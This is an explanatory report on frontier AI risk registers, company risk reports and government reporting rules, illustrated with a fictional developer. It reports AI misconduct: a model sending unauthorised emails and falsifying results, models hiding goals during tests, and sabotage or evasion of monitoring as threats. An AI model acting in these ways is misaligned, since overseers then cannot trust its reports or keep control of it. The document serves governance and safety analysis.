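| Risk indicators | Login from an unapproved device: suspend that account. Alder solves a challenge rated above eight expert hours: stop and reassess |
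| Control indicators | Log feed silent for more than 30 minutes: suspend all access. Security team catches fewer than 19 of 20 simulated stolen logins in the weekly drill: stop the tests |
| Review date | 22 March, or earlier if Quill adds testers, Alder gets new tools or Larch substitutes a newer checkpoint |
| Decision | Chief research officer accepts the risk until 16 April, when all of Quill's access expires |

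Neither a release review nor California's rules on public reports would produce this entry, since Larch isn't deploying Alder.

The indicators are the most useful part. Each pairs a number or a yes-or-no test with an action that Larch chose before anyone was under pressure to finish. The field for shared dependencies is less common, but the calculation below shows why it is useful.

Because the register also lists the company's weak points, it would be valuable to a thief. Larch should restrict who can read it but let the people responsible for adding up the company's risks see every entry.

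### How long companies must keep the records

Under the European Commission's Code, companies keep records about serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. They keep model documentation, including descriptions of tests and safeguards, for at least ten years after putting the model on the market. California's SB 53 sets a narrower duty. A developer that redacts a document the law requires it to publish must keep the unredacted information for five years.

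Neither law's retention period clearly covers entry 41. If Larch never sells Alder, the European ten-year period has no starting date. California's five-year period would apply only if Larch published some of the same information with parts blacked out. Signatories to the Code must keep track of their main risk decisions, but they can wait until the AI Office requests that information to put it in one place.

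That seems inconsistent with the Code's introduction, which warns that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before the company learns of it. If a company waits for a request before assembling its records, some of them may no longer exist. Larch would do better to keep each entry for as long as it keeps the model's weights, and for several years afterwards.

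### Why risks have to be added up

Suppose a company has ten activities like Larch's tests, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a severe event in a given year. Every owner can reasonably describe their own risk as small. If the activities are independent, the chance that all ten get through the year safely is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or 90.4 per cent. The chance of at least one severe event is therefore

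1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6 per cent.

Several risks that are each below 5 per cent a year can combine to almost 10 per cent in a single year, and to almost 40 per cent over five years at the same rate. A company that sends only risks above 5 per cent to senior management would never send any of them.

Suppose a company runs ten activities, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a severe event in a given year. The chance of at least one event that year is at most 10 per cent, the sum of the ten chances, even if the activities are not independent. If one shared fault is the only cause of all ten events, the chance is 1 per cent, but the company would face all ten at once.

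Shared causes do more damage to safeguards. Suppose that Larch's login check and its log alerts each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together 10 per cent of 10 per cent of the time, which is 1 per cent. Now suppose that half of each one's failures come from outages of the identity service on which both depend. Those outages happen 5 per cent of the time and disable both safeguards. In the remaining 95 per cent of the time, each safeguard fails for its own reasons about 5.3 per cent of the time, so both fail together in

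0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² = 5.3 per cent of cases.

The second safeguard appeared to cut the failure rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but it cuts it only to about 5.3 per cent. Anyone testing the safeguards separately would miss this, because each still fails exactly 10 per cent of the time. Someone reading the whole register might notice that a dozen entries rely on the same identity service.

The Code requires a company to judge whether a model's overall systemic risk is acceptable, as well as each risk separately. This judgment covers only one model, so the company would have to combine the risks across its models itself. Combining them across the industry is harder still. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how to measure risk in a way that shows how it accumulates across many developers, particularly when some measure only marginal risk, the risk a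 model adds to what is already available. Ten developers could each correctly report adding only a small risk, even if the combined increase were large.

### Using a register when the probabilities are unknown

People rarely know these probabilities for AI. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) that AI systems are changing faster than anyone can reliably assess their risks, and that current methods often depend on selective testing and undocumented assumptions. Many of the worst events have never happened, so there is no past rate to use. If the 1 per cent in the example could be anything from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the yearly total for the ten activities could range from 1 to 40 per cent.

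The Code allows companies to use words such as "moderate" or "unlikely" instead of numbers. This is more honest than giving falsely precise numbers, but a company can't add ten "unlikely" entries together to get a total. It could assign a rough numerical range to each word and report the total as a range, which would at least show senior managers how uncertain the total is.

Much of a register's value doesn't depend on the estimates. Larch can use it to find out how many outside parties have access to models without refusals, which entries have no owner, which review dates have passed and how many controls depend on the same service. After a near miss, Larch can also check what the owner believed at the time. These benefits are modest, but several of the failures described so far involved people who didn't know, or didn't act on, something their colleagues could have told them.

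### Which risks companies acknowledge

Outsiders can't normally read a company's risk register, but they can see which risks the company mentions in public. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, October 2026) studied the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. It used 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model sorted passages by whether they acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and human reviewers checked the result for each company and risk.

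Of the 100 largest companies, 32 per cent acknowledged no AI risk. For the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 54 to 70. The interval is wide because each randomly chosen company represents nine. Intervals are wider still for small groups. General-purpose AI developers in the top 1,000 acknowledged an estimated 5.7 risks on average, but the interval runs from 2.4 to 9.0 because the sample includes only 15 of them.

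The researchers compared the results with a survey of 272 experts, summarised in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts rated dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (racing at the expense of safety) and weaponisation among the most severe risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 35 acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks, four acknowledged dangerous capabilities and none acknowledged competitive dynamics. Across all the risks, the correlation between severity and acknowledgement was −0.16. Saeri and colleagues treat this as no relationship, but the interval runs from −0.54 to 0.28, so a fairly strong negative relationship or a weak positive one is also possible.

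Among the 13 general-purpose developers in the top 100, eleven acknowledged discrimination as a risk and two acknowledged misalignment, in which a model acts against its designers' or users' goals. These counts are weak evidence about the companies at the frontier. The study left out OpenAI and Anthropic because they weren't publicly listed. It also excluded system cards and other documents about single models, so a company that discussed misalignment only there would be counted as not acknowledging it.

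The study is even weaker evidence about internal registers, because a company may record a risk carefully without publishing it, or publish a statement without acting on it. Its most relevant finding is probably that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some measure against AI risks but rarely linked it to a particular risk. A register makes that link by listing each risk scenario with its controls.

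### Orphan risks

Some risks go unrecorded because they fall outside the categories a company has chosen to track. Andrew Maynard calls them "orphan risks" in Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a comparison of documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. He rewrote it from a draft made with Fable 5, an Anthropic model. His main example is persuasion. OpenAI tracked it in its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, with its own scale from low to critical. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework and left it to usage policies and investigations of misuse, which had no published thresholds. In May 2026 much of the same risk returned as "harmful manipulation" in a document OpenAI produced to meet Californian and European requirements.

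Maynard sees little evidence that the danger itself had suddenly grown in between. He suggests that risks tend to stay in companies' own frameworks if they are measurable, severe, easy to audit and can be addressed with little competitive disadvantage.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for removing persuasion. Its revised 2025 framework was for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and persuasion didn't fit. A framework that covers everything can distract people from the worst outcomes. But a company shouldn't use such a high cut-off for its register as well, because the register could then omit an event that killed 100 people. The California Legislature used a much lower cut-off for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain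 kinds.

Other risks have no owner because of how a company divides its work. Each model may have an owner while nobody is responsible for the danger from two models used together, or from a safety committee that is losing influence. One remedy is to let any employee add a risk to the register without naming an owner, and require a senior executive to assign one by a fixed date. When the company drops a risk from its published framework, it should keep the entry in the register and record who now handles the risk.

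### When registers become paperwork

A common objection is that staff will fill in the register to satisfy managers or regulators and carry on as before. Saeri and colleagues cite research on environmental and social reporting which found that companies sometimes disclose instead of changing what they do. AI companies' published frameworks already allow this, since Stelling and colleagues found that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. Lawyers may also prefer vague entries, because a candid one could become evidence in a lawsuit.

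The objection applies most to long registers. Someone who owns 60 entries will probably copy most of them forward at each review, and a frontier model can change a lot between reviews. Larch could keep full entries for its most serious scenarios and a line or two for everything else. It could also update indicators automatically from login systems and computing records, so owners don't have to remember to do it.

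Larch can check whether its register affects decisions by listing every threshold crossed in the past year and what happened next. If Quill's log feed went silent for two hours and the testers kept working, the 30-minute limit in entry 41 did not affect what they did. If no thresholds were crossed all year, Larch should check whether it set them too high and whether the monitoring was working.

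## What a company-wide risk report contains

Larch's directors need a periodic risk report because they couldn't make much use of the register itself, which might hold hundreds of entries, some of them changing every week. The report contains an argument, based on those records, about how dangerous the company's activities are at a given date, along with the evidence for it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February and about 100 pages long, is a detailed public example. It differs from a system card mainly in scope. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers one model, while the risk report covers all the company's activities, including models that only its staff use. The report assesses the models' capabilities together with their safeguards and gives an overall rating for each kind of risk. Anthropic expects to publish a new risk report every three to six months.

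### The policy behind the reports

Anthropic introduced the reports in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The original policy required a set of protections for each level of capability. Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

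Anthropic removed that general commitment from version 3.0, reasoning that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now separates its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay a "highly capable" model only in certain conditions, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress.

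A risk report is a weaker check than the rule it partly replaces, because no particular finding obliges the company to stop. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it should affect the company's plans. They then send the report, with criticism from separate internal reviewers, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Staff with ordinary clearance can read the unredacted text.

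The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July, so successive risk reports may follow slightly different rules.

### The February 2026 report

Anthropic assessed four threats.

| Threat | What could happen | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research | Very low but not negligible |
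| Automated research | Models speed up research so much that they upset the balance of power or bring on other AI dangers | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | People with limited resources use a model to obtain such a weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | A better-resourced group creates a weapon far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

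Anthropic rates risks in words, not percentages. It uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. An event could therefore meet California's much lower threshold without being the kind that Anthropic is rating.

Sabotage takes up nearly half of the report. Anthropic concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, which it describes as its most capable model and the one its staff used most. The argument has four steps:

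1. Anthropic's training methods are unlikely to produce a model with persistent dangerous goals. People had used a similar predecessor, Opus 4.5, widely and without warning signs of such goals.
2. Tests of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of dangerous goals. They did find lesser faults, such as sending unauthorised emails to complete a task and falsifying results when a software tool failed.
3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from those tests.
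4. The model has a limited ability to reason without leaving a readable trace and to carry out long plans, so existing safeguards would probably catch an ambitious attempt.

Anthropic then applies this argument to eight ways sabotage could help cause a catastrophe. One is deliberately poor work on safety research. Each act would be easy, but the model would have to do it very often to cause a catastrophe, so Anthropic relies mainly on evidence that the model isn't inclined to do so. It rates monitoring as only a weak defence here. Anthropic thinks selective poor work would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time a given experiment or safeguard takes, because people still take part in all the critical research.

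The most useful part of the report is probably a table of circumstances that would put the argument in doubt. For example, Anthropic would have to reconsider the argument if fewer than 25 technical staff could see what a new model was doing in a setting where one of the eight dangers clearly applied, or if it fine-tuned a model with at least five times as much reinforcement learning as the last one. These limits resemble the risk indicators in a register, but crossing one reopens the argument and doesn't by itself stop the work.

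Anthropic admits to weaknesses in its safeguards. It had not tested its automatic monitoring from end to end, and it was not confident that staff reports would reveal every important kind of bad behaviour.

Anthropic judged the risks to be low for all four threats. It also concluded that its development of AI so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because it keeps the company in a position to do beneficial work. That conclusion is much harder to check than the ratings, since nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had stopped developing AI.

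### Redactions and outside review

Anthropic removed one appendix from the public version and withheld some details about Claude Gov, its model for classified government work, to protect intellectual property. The policy also allows redactions for legal reasons, public safety and privacy.

Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. In April, Anthropic (2026) amended the policy so that the trust can request a review and approve the choice of reviewers.

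METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research, using some non-public material. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic had shown this. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that models might greatly speed up AI research before they could do all of it.

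METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic's procedure already calls for separate internal reviewers to look for such weaknesses, so METR's review is a good reason to have outsiders read the report as well.

### Anthropic's earlier and later reports

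Anthropic first tried the format on a single threat, sabotage by Claude Opus 4. It finished this pilot report on 26 October 2025, using evidence gathered up to 20 August, and included reviews by an internal team and by METR (Anthropic, 2025). The pilot covered nine routes to catastrophe, according to METR's list. The February report covers eight, with no separate route for leaks that sabotage the developer.

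Anthropic had promised a sabotage report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5 because its tests were becoming less decisive. It explained in February 2026 that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

Anthropic published its second full risk report, which is 186 pages long, on 14 August 2026. In it, the company disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported.

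Anthropic also raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks before the August report, the system card for Opus 5 had still cited a "very low" rating for Claude Fable 5. The rating changed because of incidents elsewhere in the company, which shows what a company-wide report can add.

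A risk report can include only the faults that someone has found. The August report also revealed one that its predecessor had missed. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to block dangerous requests. As a result, it raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". The gap must have begun by mid-September 2025, so it was probably open when Anthropic rated the same risk "very low but not negligible" in February.

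The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* of being sceptical of the company's risk reports until the August one, in which Anthropic revealed alarming information that it didn't have to. This reasoning assumes, as thezvi concedes, that the company is not silently leaving out the worst information.

### Related documents from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards that work against both malicious insiders and misaligned models. They also cite Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which gives examples of protections for internal uses where a model might undermine human control.

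Frameworks describe what a company intends to do, while Anthropic's risk reports give its findings at a particular date. Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, is closer to a risk report than a framework is. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) treats that safety case as a possible component of the safety cases that other companies would need before using a frontier model.

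A company with a long risk report doesn't necessarily test its models better. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the highest overall grade but ranks OpenAI first on risk assessment, because OpenAI has a broader set of evaluations and works with various outside testers.

### A common standard for internal use

A shared format would make companies easier to compare. Delaney and colleagues wrote one for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, in April 2026, and designed it to suit the Californian, New York and European rules on internal use.

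Developers are asked to make a safety case about two threats: a model that misbehaves on its own initiative, and an insider (an employee or contractor with privileged access) who misuses, steals or alters a model. Either could sabotage the company's AI research, cause a catastrophe directly or put a copy of the model's weights beyond the company's control.

For each threat, the developer considers means, motive and opportunity. Means are the abilities needed to cause the harm, motive is the inclination to cause it, and opportunity is the chance to cause it undetected, given the company's access rules, monitoring and other safeguards. Delaney and colleagues credit these factors to then-forthcoming METR work, probably the *Frontier Risk Report (Feb–Mar 2026)*, which METR released on 19 May, according to its publications list, *Featured Research*.

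| Factor | Evidence about a misbehaving model | Evidence about insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores on hard general, software and AI research tests; the model's contribution to the company's real research; how far people can read and trust its reasoning | Trials of how much more the internal model helps with weapons or cyberattacks than public models do; tests of dangerous knowledge; whether it refuses harmful requests from staff |
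| Motive | Behaviour when the model appears to be unobserved; cases of gaming its training rewards; signs of deception in its internal workings; worrying behaviour in ordinary use | Background checks for high-risk roles; breaches of security rules, malicious or not; how the company flags and reviews worrying conduct, with totals |
| Opportunity | What the model does and what it has permission to change; human review of its work; how well monitoring performs; adversarial tests of the controls; past incidents | Access rules and the number of people at each level; logging; approvals for sensitive operations; training and confidential help for staff under outside pressure; security tests and breaches |

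Benchmarks alone are a poor guide to what a model can do. Delaney and colleagues suggest that a developer also report what share of the company's software tasks the model can complete, and compare what the company spends on using models for AI research with its researchers' salaries. These figures would help outsiders see how quickly models are taking over the developer's work.

As evidence about motive, they want developers to report worrying incidents even if nobody has confirmed that the model was misaligned. If another company finds serious misalignment in its models, a developer should also explain why it doesn't expect the same in its own. As evidence about opportunity, they value tests of the whole set of controls. For example, researchers can train a model to attempt sabotage and see whether the company's monitoring detects the attempts.

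The evidence on insiders goes further beyond companies' current practice. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission in February that stopping sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than it had yet made. A malicious employee could exploit details of vetting and access controls, so the developer would send this evidence to regulators in a confidential annex, separate from the evidence on misbehaving models. The public would learn less about insider risk, but publishing the annex could increase that risk.

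Delaney and colleagues also set rules for writing the report. Developers should present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and put bounds on their uncertainty where they can. If they leave out a listed kind of evidence, they should explain why, so that readers can tell a sensible omission from a gap in the work. METR did this in its 2025 assessment of GPT-5, explaining that the model's limited abilities made some sabotage tests unnecessary. A technical annex should give enough detail for others to repeat the tests. When deciding what to redact, developers should consider that a misbehaving model might read the report.

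Not every report needs all of this. Developers can reuse recent results that are still valid, and a routine quarterly report can mostly reaffirm the previous one.

### The reporting procedure over one quarter

Under the standard, a developer asks three questions:

1. Does the system pose a higher risk than any the developer has released? It may be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or use a new training method that makes misalignment harder to rule out.
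2. Has the earlier safety case stopped being valid? An increase in means, motive or opportunity is enough, and a serious unforeseen incident should also prompt a new case. The developer then has 14 days to send the regulator a full update, or a shorter one if only part of the case has failed.
3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, a quarterly report is due.

Suppose Larch starts using its model Alder, with refusals removed, on 1 March 2027. Larch's existing safety case is based on the assumption that internal models refuse dangerous requests.

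| Date | Event | What Larch must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Alder enters internal use with fewer safeguards than any public Larch model | Send a full update by 15 March, because the safety case no longer holds |
| 15 March | Larch sends the update | Count three months from this date |
| 10 May | Larch gives Alder a tool for looking up office holidays | Nothing now, though it may mention the tool in its next report |
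| 15 June | Three months have passed since the last report | Send a quarterly report, which can be short if little has changed |

If the new tool in May had let Alder run commands on the machines that train Larch's models, it would have given Alder more opportunity to cause harm, and Larch would have had to provide an update by 24 May. Several small tools could also add up to a substantial change, so the quarterly report is useful even when no single tool requires an update.

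According to Larch's register, Quill Testing starts work with this version of Alder on 8 March, so eight outside testers could use it for a week before the update is due. The 14-day limit gets information to a regulator fairly quickly, but Larch needs its own check before anyone starts.

A periodic report can go out of date quickly. Anthropic's February report named Opus 4.6 as the company's most capable model. On 24 February 2026, the day the new policy took effect, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, became available inside the company. Delaney and colleagues' 14-day period, counted from that date, would have ended on 10 March. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks after the internal release, and published a risk update about it that month.

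Anthropic's policy at the time allowed 30 days for a public discussion, counted from when the company determined that an internal model was in scope, so these dates alone don't prove that it missed a deadline. Anthropic revised its approach to such updates in May. It had also put Mythos Preview through a 24-hour review before deploying it internally, the kind of early check that Larch would need.

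### Weaknesses of the standard

Delaney and colleagues warn that arguments based on a lack of means are the most likely to weaken over time. This was already happening at Anthropic, whose February case depended heavily on the limits of Opus 4.6. By August, models scored too well on its best task-based tests of automated research for the tests to be very informative. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about motive to become the most important. Motive is very hard to measure, because some models have behaved well in tests while keeping different goals.

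The three factors are not independent either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 50 per cent chance of having the means for some act of sabotage, a 2 per cent chance of having the motive and a 10 per cent chance of getting the opportunity. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that a more capable successor certainly has the means. It may also be better at recognising tests, so Larch has to raise its estimate of the chance of a motive to 5 per cent, and better at finding weak controls, which raises the chance of an opportunity to 30 per cent. The chance of all three is then 1.5 per cent, fifteen times as high, although the chance of having the means only doubled.

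Another weakness is that comparing a model with public systems can hide risk that builds up over successive releases. Delaney and colleagues ask a developer to show that internal use adds little risk compared with publicly available AI and other tools, which is reasonable if the public systems are fairly safe. But suppose public AI creates a 1 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophe, and Larch's internal model adds a tenth of a percentage point. If Larch later releases that model, the next one starts from a baseline of 1.1 per cent. After ten such models, each adding an amount Larch could call small, the yearly chance has doubled to 2 per cent.

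Anthropic's policy is stricter on this point and also requires an analysis of absolute risk. If a comparison with other developers' systems plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

Under both the standard and Anthropic's policy, the company assesses itself. Developers choose most of the evidence and sometimes use a model for part of the assessment. To check whether its training tasks rewarded power-seeking, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 to score each one from 0 to 100 for concern. The grader failed to run on a small minority of tasks, and none of the rest scored above 18. This may be a sensible way to screen many tasks, but readers have to trust one Claude model's judgement about the training of the next.

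Executives may approve a report that they don't understand. Barrett and colleagues argue that a safety case used to be good evidence that the people who wrote it understood it, but that this is less certain when teams work under time pressure and use AI to write documents that look coherent. They propose that each decision-maker sign a statement showing that they can explain and challenge the argument, and listing what they don't understand. They tried the method on two scenarios, one involving a fictional robotics company, but have not yet tested whether it measures a real person's understanding.

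### What a full company report would add

A report that fully met Delaney and colleagues' standard would not cover the whole company. The standard leaves out accidents caused by a model's lack of ability, attacks by outside hackers who have no help from an insider, and harm that insiders cause without using internal models. These limits are sensible for a report on internal use, but the company still needs to report each of those risks to senior management.

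Anthropic's February report has a wider scope but covers only the company's priority threats. It has no separate section on large-scale cyberattacks or on harmful manipulation, although the European Code requires signatories to consider both. Anthropic addresses any further legal requirements in separate documents, so a director who wanted a complete account would have to combine several documents.

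Larch could build a company-wide report around the safety case for internal use and add the following.

| Addition | What Larch would report |
|---|---|
| Models | Every version and who can run it, including small models with unusual knowledge or permissions |
| Partners and affiliates | Quill's access, any training done by Rowan, and who holds the logs for rented machines |
| Research secrets | Who can read Larch's training methods, and any known or suspected theft |
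| Combined risk | A total across the register, given as a range, and the controls that many entries share |
| Incidents and near misses | When Larch discovered, escalated and disclosed each one |
| Thresholds | Each warning threshold crossed since the last report, and what the risk's owner did |
| Oversight | Safety committees closed, key reviewers who left and safety budgets cut |
| Omissions | Activities that the report doesn't cover, with reasons |

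Larch should assign the entry on oversight to someone who neither made those changes nor reports to the managers who did. That person should use records such as minutes, staff lists and budgets.

Length is also a practical problem. Anthropic's second report was almost twice as long as its first, and a report with all of these additions could be even longer. Larch's directors would need a few pages at the front that list the changed ratings, the reasons for the changes and the decisions the board has to make.

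## What developers must report to governments

California, New York and the European Union all require frontier developers to report on severe risks, but none requires a report as broad as the one Larch could write for its directors. What officials learn, and how soon, depends largely on how each jurisdiction defines a reportable risk or incident.

### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

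SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, rests on two definitions. The California Legislature defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion of property damage. All of the harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

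- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The wording on cyberattacks may also exclude more than the legislature intended, because a criminal who directs a model step by step through a billion-dollar attack is arguably providing human oversight.

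A "critical safety incident" is an event that a developer has to report. There are four kinds.

| Event | Harm needed before it counts |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm from that event |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and must not occur in a test designed to elicit it |

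New York's RAISE Act uses the same two definitions almost word for word.

### What California requires developers to publish

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework covers ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased weights. Two of the topics concern the company more than any one model. The developer must describe how its internal governance ensures that it carries out its own processes, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also explain how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively internally.

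The developer reviews the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Most of the required items are basic, such as the model's languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report, so the law mostly makes an existing practice mandatory.

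### What California receives in confidence

SB 53 requires large developers to send the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing.

The quarterly summary is the closest of the American filings to a company-wide report, because it covers all the frontier models a developer uses internally and doesn't depend on a release. But the law sets no minimum content for it, and its quality depends on the underlying assessment. A company that starts using a new model the day after filing could use it for three months before the next summary is due. Delaney and colleagues' standard, with its 14-day updates, would give officials much earlier notice.

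Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On the reporting form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend its report as it learns more, but the law doesn't require amendments or an analysis of the cause.

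Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the agency's web page on the law, links to a secure portal where developers file incident reports and internal-use summaries, and where members of the public can also report incidents. The page gives no filing totals. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymised, aggregated yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The law doesn't require a similar report on the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn how many the state receives.

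Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to file or publish a required document, fails to report an incident, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or fails to follow its own framework. That is a small sum for these companies. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, or about $1 million every 35 minutes. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so because its penalty clause covers only large developers.

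### New York's stricter version

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). This amendment repealed the earlier version and replaced it with one much closer to California's law. New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the companion bill in the Assembly, gives a start date of 1 January 2027.

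The biggest difference is the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours from when the developer has a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

New York also gives its regulator more power. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a dedicated office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers. Under the act, a developer needs the office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas in California it can set its own schedule. The office can share those summaries with other government bodies. California's sharing provision covers incident reports and reports from staff but doesn't mention the summaries.

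The office may also write new rules. The New York State Legislature suggests that these could require developers to provide more information after an incident or to send their frameworks directly to the office. This power may matter more than the 72-hour deadline, because officials could fill gaps without waiting for a new law.

Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that fails to file the ownership statement described earlier, or files false information and doesn't correct it, can be fined $1,000 a day.

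California and New York can each let developers follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California would not. If Congress or a federal agency creates such a rule, California could therefore receive less information than it does now.

### The European model report

The EU's Code of Practice requires a Safety and Security Model Report, which gives regulators much more evidence than either state's law does. The European Commission lists the report's core contents in three measures.

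| Measure | What the company tells the AI Office |
|---|---|
| 7.1 | What the model can do, how the company developed it and has used it, which versions exist and how they differ in risk, and how the model is meant to behave |
| 7.2 | Why the risks are acceptable and with what safety margin, what would undermine that argument, and how the company decided to proceed |
| 7.3 | How it identified and estimated the risks, all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, the limits of its safeguards, and its plans for the model over the next six months |

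The random samples are especially valuable because officials can use them to check whether a test measured what the company claims. Measure 7.2 resembles the table in Anthropic's February report of circumstances that would put its argument in doubt.

The company must give the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The company can take up to 15 more business days if it immediately provides an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The company publishes only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

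Measure 9.3 sets incident deadlines by type of harm. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for violations of fundamental rights. The period starts when the company learns of its model's involvement or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It sends a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of the resolution.

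*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. According to the guide, signatories were expected to comply from August 2025, with enforcement starting in August 2026.

### The filings side by side

| Rules | What | Who files | When | To whom | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
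| SB 53 and RAISE | Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days | Developer's website | Yes, with redactions |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Before or at deployment | Developer's website | Yes, with redactions |
| SB 53 | Summary of internal-use assessments | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Cal OES | No |
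| RAISE | Summary of internal-use assessments | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
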